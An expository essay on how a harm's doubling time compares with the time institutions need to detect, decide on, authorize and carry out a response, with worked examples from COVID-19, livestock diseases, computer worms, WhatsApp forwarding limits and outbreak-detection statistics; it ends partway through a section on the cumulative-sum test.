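# Propagation doubling time versus institutional decision time

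## Doubling time and the four delays in a response

Some harms, such as infections, computer worms and bank runs, grow by doubling because the amount added each day depends on the amount already there. The health ministries, regulators and companies that have to stop them need days or weeks to notice the problem, discuss it, get permission and act, and this response time has little to do with the size of the problem. Their success depends largely on how their response time compares with the harm's doubling time.

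Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Challenges in control of COVID-19* that confirmed cases in the first European wave doubled about every three days before governments restricted contact, with individual countries ranging from 2.2 to 4.3 days. On 13 March 2020 the British government told people with symptoms to isolate at home. Daily confirmed cases kept growing at the same rate for about nine days, doubling three times for a roughly eightfold rise, before growth slowed. Italy's cases followed a similar course after schools closed nationwide on 5 March.

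The course of the illness accounted for most of those nine days. A newly infected person took about five days to develop symptoms and, in the UK, about five more to reach a hospital, where most testing then took place. Most people counted during those nine days had caught the virus before the measure began, so no order could have kept them out of the count. Infections may have slowed before the count did, but hospitals still had to treat people who were already infected.

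### Growth rate and doubling time

The growth rate, written r, is the proportional increase per unit of time. SPI-M-O (2025), the UK government's epidemic modelling group, describes it as approximately the share by which infections rise or fall per day, as long as the daily change is small. If r stays constant, a harm of starting size N₀ reaches after time t the size

N(t) = N₀ × e^(rt)

The doubling time is the value of t at which e^(rt) equals 2. Since the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693, the conversion in both directions is

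doubling time = 0.693 / r  and  r = 0.693 / doubling time

with both quantities in the same unit. Pellis and colleagues put British growth in March 2020 at 0.24 per day, which gives 2.9 days. For an outbreak of lumpy skin disease, a viral infection of cattle, in Sardinia in 2025, *Transmission Dynamics and Control of the 2025 Lumpy Skin Disease Epidemic* reports 0.366 per week, and hence a doubling time of 1.9 weeks.

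Percentage rises need one more step because they compound. A rise of g per period corresponds to r = ln(1 + g). When African swine fever spread through Vietnam's pig farms in 2019, the number of newly affected communes rose by 7.6% a week, according to *A spatiotemporal analysis of the spread of African swine fever in Vietnam*. This gives an r of 0.073 per week and a doubling time of 9.5 weeks. At such speeds, the shortcut of dividing 0.693 by the percentage causes only a small error. The error is larger at COVID-19's speed, where a three-day doubling time corresponds to a daily rise of 26% and the shortcut gives 2.7 days.

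Early estimates of doubling time can be unreliable. The Sardinian estimate is based on four weeks in which outbreaks rose from four a week to fourteen, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 9.2 weeks. For COVID-19, the most cited early papers gave doubling times of five to seven days. With a six-day doubling time, a nine-day delay would have meant slightly less than a threefold rise, rather than the eightfold rise that a three-day doubling time gives.

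Doubling times also change during an outbreak. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, confirmed cases of Ebola disease caused by the Bundibugyo virus rose from 8 on 14 May 2026 to 2,073 on 14 July, according to *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections*. The total doubled eight times in 61 days, or once every seven to eight days. Some of this speed came from testing catching up. *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* records 246 suspected cases alongside the eight confirmed ones when the government declared the outbreak. From mid-July to mid-November, the confirmed total doubled about every seven weeks. In the week to 17 November, it rose by 4.5%, from 11,145 to 11,645, according to Contagion Live's *Ebola Outbreak Climbs to 11,645 Cases as Deaths Near 5700* (2026). At that rate, the next doubling would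 take about 16 weeks.

Epidemiologists under pressure often have to assume a growth rate. *Estimation of the size of the Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus* used doubling times of 7, 10 and 14 days (growth rates of 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05 per day). With 240 deaths and a fatality rate of 26%, a 7-day doubling time implied 756 cases and a 14-day doubling time implied 471. Deaths lag behind infections, so faster growth means more new cases for each death.

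The better-known reproduction number, R, is a poor substitute for the growth rate when someone has to decide by a deadline, because it measures how many people one infected person infects but not how quickly. Plus' *The growth rate of COVID-19* compares HIV and measles at an R of 2. The HIV epidemic grows slowly, since months pass between one infection and the next, while the measles epidemic grows very fast. Even for COVID-19 alone, Pellis and colleagues showed that an R of 2.2 fits a doubling time of 7.4 days under one set of assumptions about when people are infectious, and about 3.5 days under another.

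### The four delays

Imagine a respiratory infection that starts in a city with ten cases and doubles every four days.

The *detection delay* is the time from the start of a harm to the first signal that someone responsible recognizes as a possible emergency. Here it lasts eight days, until a doctor reports an odd cluster of pneumonias to the city's health office. She may have seen the first patient on day 5 but mistaken the illness for influenza. By day 8 there are 40 cases.

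The *deliberation delay* comes next. It is the time spent judging whether the signal is real and deciding what to do. A laboratory identifies the virus, and a panel of advisers meets twice before recommending on day 16 that the schools close. Another eight days have passed, and the city now has 160 cases.

The *authorization delay* is the time between a recommendation to act and permission from someone entitled to give it. The city's lawyers find that only the regional governor may close schools. The governor signs on day 20, when there are 320 cases.

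The *execution delay* lasts from the order until growth slows or reverses. Schools need notice, parents make other arrangements, and infected children keep infecting their families at home. Growth slows on day 28, when the count is 1,280.

The *total response time* is the sum of the four delays, less any overlap between them. In this case it is 28 days. If the lawyers had drafted the order while the advisers were still meeting, the four days of authorization would have overlapped with the deliberation, and the total would have been 24 days. A response is fast enough if it fits within the *available time*, which is the time a harm takes to grow from its starting size to the largest tolerable size. Suppose the hospitals can cope with 640 cases. Going from 10 to 640 takes six doublings, or 24 days, so the original response comes four days late and the overlapping one arrives just in time. If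 the infection doubled every two days, the available time would be only 12 days, and both responses would come at least 12 days late.

Public health agencies measure similar delays in real outbreaks, often against a target called 7-1-7, which allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one to notify the authorities, and seven to complete early response actions such as starting an investigation and confirming the cause. In *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023) applied the target to 41 serious events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. The medians were 6 days to detect, less than a day to notify, and 8 days to complete the early actions. Eleven events met all three targets. In *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process*, Moussana, Diallo and colleagues (2026) timed 83 African outbreaks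 of 2024 and found medians of 4 days to detection, 3 days from taking a sample to a laboratory result, and 1 day from notification to the start of a response.

These records only partly fit the four delays. The African study stops timing detection when the first patient reaches a health facility, whether or not anyone there recognizes the danger, so it probably understates the detection delay. Neither study separates the time spent judging from the time spent getting permission. Both also stop measuring when the response starts or when its first steps are complete, so they leave out the wait until growth slows.

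### Why the delays are nearly fixed

Most of the delays in a response last as long with ten cases as with ten thousand. A committee has to meet, a sample has to travel, a laboratory test has to run, a legal order has to pass through the offices that must sign it, and an infection has its own incubation period. The obstacle to detection that officials most often named to Bochner and colleagues was that health workers did not suspect the disease. The obstacle to response they named most often was a lack of ready money and staff, which a rising case count does not supply.

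The delays change a little as an outbreak grows. A large outbreak is easier to notice than a small one, and frightened officials call meetings sooner. But a laboratory may receive too many samples to process promptly, which slows confirmation when it matters most. These changes are mostly small compared with the growth in harm.

Delays differ much more between institutions and between diseases. In Thailand, *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers 1,435 events from 2024 and 2025, with medians of less than a day to detect, less than a day to notify and 2 days to complete the early response. Part of the difference from the five-country study probably comes from selection, since that study's events were chosen for being serious and the Thai set is far broader. But within the five-country study, early response also took a median of 3 days for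 viral haemorrhagic fevers and 31 for vaccine-preventable diseases. So a delay that barely changes during an emergency can still differ tenfold with the kind of emergency and, quite possibly, with what people prepared beforehand.

### Doubling times beside decision times

Some decision cycles are based on a calculation of damage. Google's *Being On-Call*, a chapter on how the company's engineers take turns answering alarms, starts from the permitted downtime. A service that must work 99.99% of the time can fail for about 13 minutes in a quarter, so the engineer on duty has to be at work within minutes of a page. Other cycles follow custom. The British cabinet normally meets on Tuesday mornings, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank, though ministers met by video for much of the pandemic. Legislation is slowest, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) gives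 the average time taken for EU laws of the 2019–2024 term. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) compares two of the fastest-spreading harms, both computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine.

| Scale | Harm and its doubling time | Human process and its usual length |
|---|---|---|
| Months | African swine fever, Vietnam, 2019: 9.5 weeks | EU law: 17 months if agreed at first reading, 39 months at second |
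| Weeks | Lumpy skin disease, Sardinia, 2025: 1.9 weeks | Early outbreak response in five countries: 8 days from notification |
| Days | COVID-19, Europe, March 2020: 3 days | UK cabinet: one meeting a week |
| Minutes | Code Red worm, 2001: 37 minutes | Google engineer answering a page: 5 minutes if urgent, 30 if not |
| Seconds | Slammer worm, 2003: 8.5 seconds | None |

A statute is too slow for every harm in the table. Even swine fever would double almost eight times in the 17 months a statute takes, if nothing checked it. COVID-19 cases could grow fivefold between two Tuesday cabinet meetings. The on-call engineer can be at her keyboard before Code Red has doubled once, but Google puts the average incident at six hours, including the repair and the written review afterwards. Code Red could double nearly ten times in that period.

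### Which harms double

A harm doubles when existing harm causes new harm. Infected people infect others, and infected machines attack other machines. In a bank run, a queue of depositors gives others a reason to join.

Many harms lack this feedback. A leaking pipe spills about the same amount every hour, so an hour's delay does as much damage on the third day as on the first. Telling the two patterns apart can take time, because a single week's figures from an outbreak can fit both. If the Congolese Ebola outbreak kept adding 500 cases a week, its total of 11,645 would double in 23 weeks and then take another 47 weeks to double again. If it kept growing by 4.5% a week, each doubling would take 16 weeks.

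An earthquake or an explosion does most of its damage before anyone can respond. Rescue still has to be quick, but the decisions that limit this damage, such as those about building codes and safety valves, have to be made beforehand. A single event can also start a harm that doubles, as when a flood contaminates drinking water and cholera spreads.

The growth of any harm eventually slows as it runs out of people, machines or money to spread to. This slowing is called *saturation*. Code Red picked internet addresses at random, so as it spread, a growing share of its attempts reached machines it had already infected. In the standard model of this process, the growth rate is proportional to the share of targets not yet infected, so it halves only once half of them are infected. Saturation therefore usually comes too late to help anyone trying to prevent the harm.

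### What preparation could change

Britain imposed its first lockdown on 23 March 2020. Imposing it one week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*. That figure comes from modelling, so its accuracy depends on the model. The Inquiry also found, independently of the modelling, that none of the UK's four governments had planned for a possible lockdown, so they had to work out how to impose one while cases were doubling.

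The alternative is a *pre-authorized playbook*, a response agreed before the event, with a trigger, a fixed action and a named person who may order it without further permission. The *trigger* is the observable condition that puts the playbook into effect. In the imagined city, it might be five unexplained pneumonias at one hospital within a week, and the chief health officer would then close the schools the same day. Such a rule risks a *false alarm*, a response to a threat that turns out not to be real. For example, five cases of ordinary influenza could close the schools.

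Two questions follow. Which of the four delays can institutions shorten in advance, through playbooks or other means? And could harms from AI double so fast that even a well-prepared institution would run out of time before anyone had made a decision?

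## How delay multiplies harm

Over a period of length t, a harm with doubling time D doubles t/D times. If T is the total response time, the size of the harm when the response takes effect is

N(T) = N₀ × 2^(T/D)

To get this from the earlier formula, N₀ × e^(rt), substitute 0.693/D for r and note that e^0.693 equals 2. The available time comes from the same equation. Setting the size equal to L, the largest tolerable size, and solving for the time gives

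available time = D × log₂(L/N₀)

where log₂(L/N₀) is the number of doublings between the starting size and the limit.

For the city imagined earlier, the formulas give 10 × 2^(28/4) = 1,280 cases and an available time of 4 × log₂(640/10) = 24 days.

Each further day of delay multiplies the final count by 2^(1/4), or 1.19, whichever of the four delays it falls in. The final count of 1,280 grows by about 240 cases whether the doctor loses a day over the first pneumonias, when the city has about 25 cases, or the lawyers lose a day two weeks later, when it has about 300.

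Extra capacity adds little time, because the available time grows only with the logarithm of capacity. If the city doubled its hospital capacity to 1,280 patients, it would gain one doubling time, or four days. A tenfold increase would add 13 days. For the first European wave of COVID-19, Pellis and colleagues estimated that doubling hospital capacity would add three days.

### Slowing the spread

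The final size depends on the response time and the doubling time only through their ratio, T/D. Halving the city's response time to 14 days leaves 3.5 doublings and 113 cases. Lengthening the doubling time to eight days while the response still takes 28 days gives the same result.

Halving a disease's growth rate doubles its doubling time, and this requires cutting infectious contacts by less than half. In the standard model, the growth rate is the rate at which a patient infects others minus the rate at which patients recover. If each patient infects 2.5 people on average, the infection rate is 2.5 times the recovery rate, so the growth rate is 1.5 times the recovery rate. Cutting infectious contacts by 30% lowers the infection rate to 1.75 times the recovery rate and the growth rate to 0.75 times, half its original value.

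The messaging app WhatsApp has used this approach against rumours. Its first version let people forward a message to 256 chats at once. In July 2018 the company lowered the limit to 20 and tested a limit of five in India, according to The Jakarta Post's *Spread of viral WhatsApp messages drops by 70%* (2020). It extended the limit of five to all users in January 2019, according to an update to its *More changes to forwarding* (2018). WhatsApp later said that its early limits had cut forwarding worldwide by 25%. In April 2020, with rumours about COVID-19 circulating, it restricted messages already forwarded many times to one chat at a time. The number of these messages fell by 70% within weeks, according to a company statement in Techzim's *WhatsApp's new limits lead to 70% drop in highly forwarded messages* (2020).

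These percentages come from the company and measure the number of messages, not how much longer a rumour took to double. De Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) estimated the effect on speed in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* by running a simulation on real networks. They joined 6,470 public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia, linked groups with members in common, and simulated an imaginary rumour spreading along the links. Users who saw it had a fixed chance of forwarding it, to at most 5, 20 or 256 groups.

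The rumour took roughly ten times as long to reach everyone under the limit of five as under the limit of 256, and up to a hundred times as long on the paper's most favourable figure. If the doubling time stretches by the same factor, a tenfold slowdown helps as much as cutting a 30-day response to three days. But a highly contagious rumour still reached the whole network eventually. The time left for a response also varied widely between countries. When the simulation used the real gaps between posts and the limit of five, the rumour reached 60% of the Indian users within 200 minutes, which is hardly enough time for fact-checkers to act. In Indonesia it took more than two weeks to reach 80%, which could plausibly give them enough time.

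The simulation leaves out private chats, where most WhatsApp conversation happens, so its speeds are only a rough guide. Still, it illustrates an advantage of slowing the spread over responding faster, which is that a forwarding limit applies to every message from the start and so slows a rumour before anyone has recognized it. The time gained helps only if someone then acts. In one set of runs, a rumour that circulated for 150 steps reached nearly everyone, but at around step 50 many users had seen it and not yet passed it on. De Freitas Melo and colleagues suggested that WhatsApp could disable forwarding for the item at that point.

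### Doubling time and delay in Europe, 2020

The eightfold rise in British cases described earlier depended on the doubling time and the delay. Pellis and colleagues estimated the two separately, from different data.

They estimated the doubling time from the daily confirmed cases that countries had reported to the World Health Organization by the end of March 2020. One method allowed the growth rate to change from day to day and showed when growth began to slow in each of the five worst-affected countries. The other fitted a straight line to the logarithm of daily cases, because a harm that doubles at a constant rate follows a straight line on that scale, with slope r. They fitted these lines for 18 countries, each over about nine days after the country's total had passed 20 cases. Growth was fastest in Switzerland and slowest in Poland.

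Case counts in a new epidemic are unreliable, but not every flaw affects the growth rate. If a country consistently finds one infection in five, its count is too low but its growth rate is unaffected. If testing fails to keep up with infections, the count grows more slowly than the epidemic. A rapid expansion of testing or a change in the case definition can make growth look faster than it is, but Pellis and colleagues thought such effects unlikely to last more than a few days or to appear in every country at once. As a check, they looked at Italian hospital and intensive-care admissions, which depend less on testing policy. These admissions doubled every two to three days.

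Pellis and colleagues estimated the delay from infection to hospital using records of individual patients. Early in an epidemic, such records understate the usual delay because most patients have only just caught the virus and those who will wait longest are not yet in the data. After correcting for this, they put the British delay at about ten days. In Singapore, patients reached hospital only 2.6 days after their first symptoms, which brings the total delay down to 7.5 days. If infections double every three days, they rise tenfold between a patient's infection and detection with the British delay, but less than sixfold with Singapore's.

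The main policy conclusion was that governments should act while cases are few. A government cannot know in advance how well people will follow a measure, so it must act early enough to leave time to see the result. If the first measure is too weak, a second will need another nine days or more to show its effect. India locked down at 434 confirmed cases and Italy at 7,375. The difference is about four doublings, or 12 days at the European growth rate, though the two countries' counts are only loosely comparable.

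Pellis and colleagues also advised governments to test people without symptoms, which shortens the delay, and to wait long enough between policy changes to see the effect of each. The same delay is dangerous when restrictions end, because infections can rise for several days while reported cases are still falling.

Estimates of a three-day doubling time reached the British government's advisers just before the first lockdown. Until then, their consensus had been five to six days. A tenfold rise takes 18 days at a doubling time of 5.5 days, but only ten days at a doubling time of three, so anyone planning on 5.5 days would have had little more than half the time they expected.

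### Adjusting measures to the latest figures

So far we have treated the response as a single event, but governments often keep adjusting it. They tighten the rules when cases rise and relax them when cases fall, hoping to keep hospitals within capacity while burdening everyone else as little as possible. Engineers call this feedback control, and a thermostat uses it to regulate a room's temperature.

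Late figures make an outbreak much harder to control. Suppose a government has planned for 1,000 infections today and expects them to double every five days for a while under mild restrictions, but the true number is 1,100. If the figures arrive ten days late, the excess will have grown from 100 to 400 by the time the government sees it, so a correction for 100 will be too weak. If the government makes a much stronger correction, the effect will not appear in the figures for another ten days. It may therefore keep tightening restrictions long after it has done enough, and then relax them too far.

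*Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled on the basis of daily test reports?* (Casella, 2020) examines how much delay a government can tolerate when it adjusts restrictions in response to test data. The model tracks people who are infected but not yet infectious, people who are infectious, and people who are still ill but no longer infectious. The government controls only the severity of restrictions, which ranges from none to the complete isolation of every person. It adjusts them according to daily reports, which describe the epidemic as it was several days earlier. Casella treated the whole population as still susceptible, because even the worst outbreaks in western Europe had infected less than 10% of people within the first few months. Any departure from the planned course therefore grows exponentially, at the epidemic's own rate r.

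The loop delay, written τ, is the time from a change in infections to the effect of the government's reaction to it. It contains all four delays, and the government incurs them again with every adjustment. Casella applied a general result by the control theorist K. J. Åström. For feedback to work with a reasonable margin of safety, the condition is

r × τ < 0.156

The safety margin here means that feedback must never amplify a disturbance to more than twice its original size. Dividing both sides by 0.693 turns the condition into one about doubling times:

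τ / D < 0.225

The loop delay must be less than about a quarter of a doubling time. At that limit, an error grows by 17% (a factor of e^0.156) before the correction reaches it.

Casella fitted the model by hand to four outbreaks. The doubling times below are from just before lockdown, when growth had already slowed. The last two columns follow from his figures.

| Country | Doubling time | Delay | Delay in doubling times | Longest delay within the bound |
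|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4.3 days | 12 days | 2.8 | 1.0 day |
| Italy | 5.2 days | 9 days | 1.7 | 1.2 days |
| France | 5.3 days | 12 days | 2.3 | 1.2 days |
| UK | 5.8 days | 10 days | 1.7 | 1.3 days |

The delays were 8 to 12 times too long, and they covered only the time until an infection appeared in reports. Casella would add two to four days to decide on and implement measures. No government could have closed this gap by meeting more often. With a delay of 9 to 12 days, the bound requires a doubling time of at least 40 to 53 days. Casella expressed this limit as a reproduction number of about 1.1, and halving the delay would raise it only to 1.2.

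### Why one strong action can work

Under Casella's other, simpler strategy, the government acts when the number of active cases (people who have tested positive and not yet recovered) reaches a threshold. It then imposes measures strong enough to bring the reproduction number below 1 and keeps them in place.

Late reports do much less damage under suppression, because the government uses them only once, to decide when to start. The government also does not need to know exactly how strong its measures are, as it would for fine adjustment, because any large enough reduction in transmission will work. In the spring of 2020, the strength of these measures was almost impossible to know. One analysis of 11 European countries, which Casella cites, estimated that a lockdown reduced transmission by anywhere between 10% and 80%. Once the epidemic is shrinking, errors shrink too.

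But the action has to be strong. By Casella's estimates, lockdown brought the reproduction number down to 0.64 in China, 0.74 in France and 0.82 in Italy. In the UK it fell only to 0.97, and new cases levelled off instead of falling.

Action must also come early because it takes time to have an effect. Active cases in Italy peaked at about eight times their level at lockdown, and in France at about ten times. The formula at the start of this section explains part of the Italian increase, since nine days of growth at a doubling time of 5.2 days gives a factor of 3.3. The rest arose because people stayed on the list of active cases for about a month, so new patients joined it faster than earlier ones recovered. When a harm lasts, as an illness does, its burden can keep rising well after its growth is stopped at the source.

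A government can allow for this when it chooses the threshold. Suppose a country has 1,000 intensive-care beds and 4% of active cases need one, which was roughly the Italian share. It has enough beds for 25,000 active cases. If cases will rise eightfold after lockdown, it has to lock down at 3,125 cases, when seven in eight beds are still empty. Casella thought politicians without mathematical training might find this factor hard to grasp until it was too late. One way to avoid this difficulty is to fix the threshold and the action beforehand, as in a pre-authorized playbook.

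### Models that tolerate longer delays

Casella offered his bound as a benchmark and acknowledged that no theorem extends it to every possible policy. It holds for one class of control rules, linear controllers, and another kind of rule might do better. But he also assumed that the government knows the disease's parameters and the effect of every restriction perfectly, which makes the bound generous.

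Other models tolerate longer delays. *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (Galante, Ravazzi and colleagues, 2022) models a government that tries to hold infections at a constant level. The government tightens restrictions in proportion to how far new infections would otherwise exceed the target, using figures that are d days old. Small deviations die out if d is less than 1.57 times the average infectious period. With the paper's eight-day period, the limit is 12.6 days, longer than any delay in the table. Beyond that limit, infections rise and fall in increasingly large swings.

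The two results are compatible because Casella's warning concerns epidemics that are still growing. When the level of infections is constant, r is zero and the doubling time is infinite, so his bound sets no limit on the delay. Together, the papers suggest that fine adjustment may hold infections level once a strong measure has stopped the growth. Even then, the 12.6-day stability limit includes no safety margin, and the calculation covers only small deviations.

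A second group of models separates how old the data are from how often governments make decisions. *Epidemic Control Modeling using Parsimonious Models and Markov Decision Processes* (2022) compares a government that reviews its measures daily with one that reviews them weekly, for a disease with a reproduction number of 3.5. With daily review, infections peak at about 0.11% of the population, and weekly review raises the peak only slightly. The best policy against such a contagious disease is strict from the start, so later reviews change little. This result supports early, strong action more than fine adjustment.

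Breda, Della Rossa and Freddi (2024), in *Viability and control of a delayed SIR epidemic with an ICU state constraint*, derived feedback rules that keep an epidemic within intensive-care capacity despite a constant incubation delay. These rules are generally not the least burdensome possible. A rule can therefore account for a known delay, but it may have to be stricter than a government with instant information would need.

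Delay can also do great harm in a model where feedback works throughout. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* compares hospital counts that arrive after 14 days with rapid public tests that report after two. In the simulation, using the faster figures cut total cases by 80% and the average level of restrictions by 6.7%. With the slower figures, the government had to react more gently to each change to avoid overshooting, and the outbreak grew in the meantime.

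Multiplying the growth rate by the delay may be too crude a test. In *How to measure the controllability of an infectious disease?*, Parag argues that neither the growth rate nor the reproduction number adequately measures how hard an outbreak is to control. He proposes two other measures, the gain margin and the delay margin, which describe how much the strength or the timing of transmission would have to change before an outbreak switched between growing and dying out. An outside expert whom Parlangeli (2024) interviewed welcomed the idea but wanted to see it tested on a real epidemic.

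### Saturation and spontaneous caution

Delay can do much less harm than the exponential formula implies. *A feedback SIR (fSIR) model highlights advantages and limitations of infection-dependent mitigation strategies* (Franco, 2020) models an epidemic in which people reduce their contacts as reported infections rise. A seven-day delay in the reports raises the peak of infections by less than 10%, and a 14-day delay raises it by 25%. Infections in the model initially double every 4.6 days, so the exponential formula would give an eightfold rise over 14 days.

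Saturation explains most of the difference. The model divides the population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. If s is the share still susceptible and R₀ the initial reproduction number, the growth rate is

r = (recovery rate) × (R₀ × s − 1)

At the start, s is close to 1 and growth is exponential. As people catch the disease, s falls and growth slows, and infections peak when s reaches 1/R₀. Franco set R₀ at 2.5, so in the version without caution the peak comes when 40% of people are still susceptible. At that point, 23% of the population is infected at the same time. The modest caution in her simulations lowers this peak by about 30%, to roughly 16%.

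A delayed warning makes little difference to a peak of that size, because the epidemic is already running short of people to infect. But hospitals would have failed long before that peak, which is why Casella considered more than a few percent infected at once to be unacceptable. Franco's result shows that delay stops mattering much once the harm is close to its natural maximum, not that a late response is safe.

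The same equation shows roughly how long the exponential formula stays accurate. With R₀ at 2.5, the growth rate has fallen by a sixth when 10% of people have been infected, and the doubling time has lengthened from 4.6 to 5.5 days. The growth rate halves when 30% have been infected, whereas the Code Red worm's halved only after it had reached half of its targets. An epidemic slows sooner because recoveries offset some of the new infections from the start. Extrapolation fails completely a little later, since ten doublings from 0.1% of the population would infect 102% of it.

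Caution can slow growth much earlier than saturation does. Casella reports that the authorities in France and China enforced no restrictions before the full lockdown, yet growth slowed well before the lockdown could have had any effect. The French doubling time lengthened from 2.8 to 5.3 days. Casella did not know why, but suspected that news from Italy had frightened people into keeping their distance. The slowdown began about 15 days before the lockdown, and in that time infections grew about sevenfold instead of the 41-fold expected at the original speed.

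A forecast that ignores such caution will exaggerate the harm from delay, in this case almost sixfold. But a government can hardly rely on this caution, because people respond to reported cases, which reach them as late as they reach ministers, and relax when the numbers improve. Franco proved that in her model caution of any strength lowers the peak. Her simulations show that it can also prolong the epidemic considerably, and that infections can surge again if people abandon it.

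Fear can also speed up a harm. In a bank run, depositors who hear the news and withdraw their money to protect themselves spread the run, so the doubling time can shorten as the alarm grows. The exponential formula, which assumes a constant doubling time, then underestimates the harm a delay will cause.

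## Detection: how far a harm has spread when it is noticed

In the imagined city, a doctor reported the outbreak at 40 cases, a number chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The size of a real outbreak at detection depends on how fast the disease spreads, how sensitive the monitoring is and how old its data are.

### From new cases to total spread

Most warning signs, such as doctor visits or traces of a virus in sewage, reflect how many people are catching the disease now, not how many have caught it so far. Jeff Kaufman's *Weekly Incidence vs Cumulative Infections* (2023) derived the relation between these two numbers for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project that looks for new pathogens in sewage.

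The number of new infections per day is the rate at which the total rises, and during exponential growth this is r times the total. Dividing by r gives

total so far = new infections per day / r

Suppose a monitor triggers an alert when new infections reach 100 a day. If the disease doubles every three days, its exponential growth rate, r, is 0.231 per day, and 433 people have caught it by the time of the alert. If it doubles every four weeks, r is 0.0248 per day and the total is about 4,040. The slower outbreak is larger at the alert because its cases have been accumulating for longer.

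In Kaufman's example, the goal is to notice a disease before 1% of the population has caught it. At that point, new infections are running at 0.69% of the population per week if total infections double weekly, but only 0.23% if they double every three weeks, so the slower disease needs a monitor three times as sensitive. The 0.69% is the current weekly rate. Kaufman describes it as the infections of the past seven days, but those come to only 0.5%, because a total that doubles weekly was half as large a week earlier.

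### Reporting lag

People take days to fall ill, see a doctor and get a test result, so the monitor shows an earlier stage of the outbreak. In *Weekly Incidence Including Delay* (2023), Kaufman added this lag to the formula. If the figures are d days old, the total has grown by a factor of 2^(d/D) since then:

total when the monitor fires = (new infections per day / r) × 2^(d/D)

If infections double every three days and the figures lag by one week, the total grows by a factor of 2^(7/3), or about 5, during the lag. When the monitor's figures reach 100 new infections a day and it raises an alarm, there have already been 2,180 infections in total, compared with 433 if there were no lag. The table adds two diseases that spread more slowly and a further three weeks of unchecked spread.

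| Doubling time | Total at 100 new infections a day | Total after a one-week lag | Total three weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 433 | 2,180 | 279,000 |
| 1 week | 1,010 | 2,020 | 16,200 |
| 4 weeks | 4,040 | 4,800 | 8,080 |

Kaufman found that the lag mattered less than expected. A monitor that can catch a disease that doubles every four weeks will also catch one that doubles every three days, as long as the lag is no more than about eleven days. But this holds only for the moment of detection. Kaufman pointed out that the response has to fit within the same time limit, and the last column shows how quickly the fast disease overtakes the others.

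The result also depends on what triggers the monitor. Kaufman suspected that sewage sequencing would respond to the total number of viral fragments found so far, which follows total infections more than new ones. A monitor that triggers at a total of 1,000 infections detects both diseases at the same total, so nothing offsets the fast disease's greater growth during the lag. After a one-week lag, the total is 5,040 for the disease with a three-day doubling time and 1,190 for the one with a four-week doubling time.

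Only part of the detection delay therefore shrinks when the harm spreads faster. Starting from a single case, the fast disease reaches 433 infections in 26 days, and the one-week lag brings the detection delay to 33 days. For the slow disease, the delay is about eleven months, including the same one-week lag.

### Why early growth looks flat

The first cases of a new disease are usually hard to tell apart from cases of familiar ones. Suppose a city's hospitals normally see 100 pneumonias a day, with a standard deviation of about 10. A new infection adds one case a day at first, and that number doubles every three days. At three-day intervals, the hospitals count about 101, 102, 104, 108, 116 and 132 pneumonias. For the first twelve days, the increase is smaller than two standard deviations, so a chart of the daily counts looks flat apart from the usual variation. On day 15 the count appears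 to jump, although the infection has grown at the same rate throughout.

Small numbers delay detection even without this background. In *Fundamental limits on inferring epidemic resurgence in real time*, Parag and Donnelly (2022) found that even with perfect reporting, nobody can reliably detect that an epidemic is growing again after a period of control without a delay of about one generation time. This is the interval between a person's infection and the infections they cause. A change from growth to decline may be apparent 5 to 10 times faster, because it usually comes when there are many more cases.

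### Hidden and mild cases

Many infected people never appear in the figures because their illness is mild or they have no access to a test. Parag, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric limits on timely interventions from noisy epidemic data*, converted this gap into time. If a monitor sees only a share ρ of infections, it reaches its threshold late by

D × log₂(1/ρ)

A monitor that detects only half of infections raises the alarm one doubling time late. One that detects one in five is 2.3 doubling times late. For the disease that doubles every three days, that is seven days, the same as the reporting lag in the earlier example. The two delays add up, so a monitor that has this lag and also misses four in five infections raises the alarm at about 10,900 infections.

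When an epidemic is shrinking, the same two flaws have opposite effects, because missing cases bring the count below a threshold too early and old figures bring it down too late. Parag and colleagues simulated epidemics in which an algorithm decided each week whether to start or end a lockdown. With parameters like those of COVID-19, flawed data delayed the start by two to four weeks but the end by less than one. For Ebola, it delayed the start by four to five weeks and the end by one to two. The simulations assumed that everyone mixes evenly, so the delays may differ in a real population.

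### Speed and false alarms

A monitor with a lower threshold could fire sooner, but it would also fire more often by chance. Deciding whether to act on an uncertain alarm is part of deliberation. The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, shows how much longer detection takes when the rate of false alarms is lower.

The test keeps a running total of how far each reading lies above normal, measured in standard deviations. Before adding a reading, it subtracts a fixed allowance, usually half the increase it is meant to detect. If the total falls below zero, it resets to zero. The alarm goes off when the total passes a threshold. In normal times the allowance pulls the total back towards zero, but after a lasting increase most readings exceed normal by more than the allowance, so the total climbs.

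Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives an example with 20 simulated readings whose average rises slightly after the tenth. The example uses an allowance of 0.25 and a threshold of 5.6, which together produce a false alarm about once in 200 readings.

| Reading number | Reading | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.57 |
| 11 (first after the change) | 2.09 | 3.40 |
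| 12 | 0.99 | 4.14 |
| 13 | 2.90 | 6.79 (alarm) |

No single reading reaches three standard deviations, so a conventional check that compares each reading separately with that threshold would have missed the change. The test detected it on the third reading after the change, partly by luck, because the readings happened to be well above their new average. By the approximation in the same lecture, an increase this small takes about 22 readings to detect on average.

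For a larger increase of one full standard deviation, Bourazas's thresholds and formula give the following delays.

| Average readings between false alarms | Threshold | Average readings to detect the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.85 | 6.1 |
| 200 | 3.50 | 7.4 |
| 500 | 4.39 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 5.07 | 10.5 |

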